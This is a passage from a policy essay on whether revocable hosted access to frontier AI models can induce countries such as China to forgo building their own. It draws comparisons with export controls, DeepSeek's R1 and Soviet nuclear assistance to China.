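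DeepSeek's R1 shows that a capable team can do a lot with American chips it already has, but not that China could do without them. Those who think the controls failed often point to R1, and *Dependence Day?*, by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, notes how close it came to the leading models despite the American restrictions. But DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls. Washington banned their sale to China in October 2023. Lanzhou's engineers similarly relied on Soviet machines they already had.

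It is harder to tell whether China would have built its chip industry without the controls. The October 2026 draft lists design technology for advanced AI chips among the technologies China wants to protect, so Beijing evidently thinks it has something worth copying. The controls guaranteed Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best American products, but China had already set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI while speeding up work on Chinese chips, and nobody can yet say which effect will be larger.

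### A capability that falls behind

China's first atomic bomb kept its value when other countries built better ones, because an enemy still had to reckon with the possible loss of a city. Many uses of AI are more competitive. A company or an army with last year's model may be worse off than before if its rivals have this year's, even though its own model works as well as ever.

A supplier can therefore punish a country without taking back anything the country has kept. Members of the agreement would keep receiving better models, while the expelled country would have to rely on its old ones or find a substitute. The size of the penalty and the appeal of the original reward both depend on the gap between the supplier's best model and the best one the country can get elsewhere.

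That gap may be fairly small. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. The cost of reaching a given level of performance is also falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $310 in a year and less than $100 in two years.

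Falling costs make access cheaper for a supplier to offer and for an expelled country to replace. But they only help the expelled country catch up with what its former partners had earlier, not with what those partners have now.

For some dangerous uses, it hardly matters that a model is out of date. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear. Withdrawing access would come too late in such a case, just as the Soviet recall came too late to prevent a Chinese bomb. A supplier worried about these uses has to keep the capability out of the model it shares, or screen requests from the start.

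### Is revocable access a good inducement?

Hosted access has a clear advantage over the kind of help Moscow gave, because a member of the agreement would need the supplier every day and so would always have something to lose. China could keep its diffusion machines whatever it did about Taiwan or the test ban. The supplier can also watch how people use a hosted model. Anthropic, for example, required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to detect attempts to bypass its safeguards. And a government with cheap access to an excellent model might decide not to train its own, which would leave fewer frontier projects to monitor.

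The main objection is that a service that is easy to withdraw is hard to rely on. A government asked to give up its own AI programme has to consider what would happen if the supplier's policy or president changed. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives the example of China, which might fear that if it stopped developing the most advanced AI, the United States would break its promise, keep control of the technology and leave China with nothing. Starting with small, reversible steps could help, as could agreeing on penalties in advance or placing valuable assets in escrow, to be forfeited by whichever side breaks the agreement. But these methods could fail if AI made the leading country so powerful that it could break its word with little consequence.

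Clare and colleagues raise the related problem that some countries want a share of AI's benefits to become more independent, while hosted access could give frontier states a new way to influence them. Such a country might accept the access and use it to build a replacement as fast as possible. Once the supplier had carried out a threat to withdraw access, the country would have no further reason to comply, as Moscow discovered with China after 1960.

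A supplier would also have to know that a member had cheated. Inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see little of what companies do in the data centres where they train frontier models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If detection took a year, the cheating country would have another year of answers to train on.

Hosted access is therefore likely to work best on countries that could not build a frontier model anyway. They would gain a lot from it and could keep little if it were withdrawn, although open models limit how much they would give up in return. Hosted access is a much weaker offer to China, or to a united and determined Europe. To persuade them to stop building frontier models, a supplier would probably have to offer something they could keep, such as chips in their own territory, which it could not easily take back.

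This judgement could change with better evidence on whether countries with assured access spend less on training their own models than similar countries without it. If they do, hosted access restrains them even if nobody withdraws it. If they spend more, it is probably helping them to build replacements. European budgets over the next few years will give a first indication, although the effect of the June order will be hard to separate from that of plans already under way.

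Researchers could measure what people keep by giving some teams a frontier model for six months, taking it away, and comparing their work with that of matched teams that never had it. Some of the teams given the model could keep its answers and train their own models on them, under different limits on the number of requests. This would show how much of the remaining capability came from distillation and how much from what the staff had learned. Regularly measuring the gap between hosted and downloadable models would show how long a team that lost access would take to recover.

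The most useful evidence would be a case where a supplier suspended access, named a condition for restoring it, and the other government met the condition. Neither the Soviet letter of 1959 nor the American order of 2026 gave the other side that choice.
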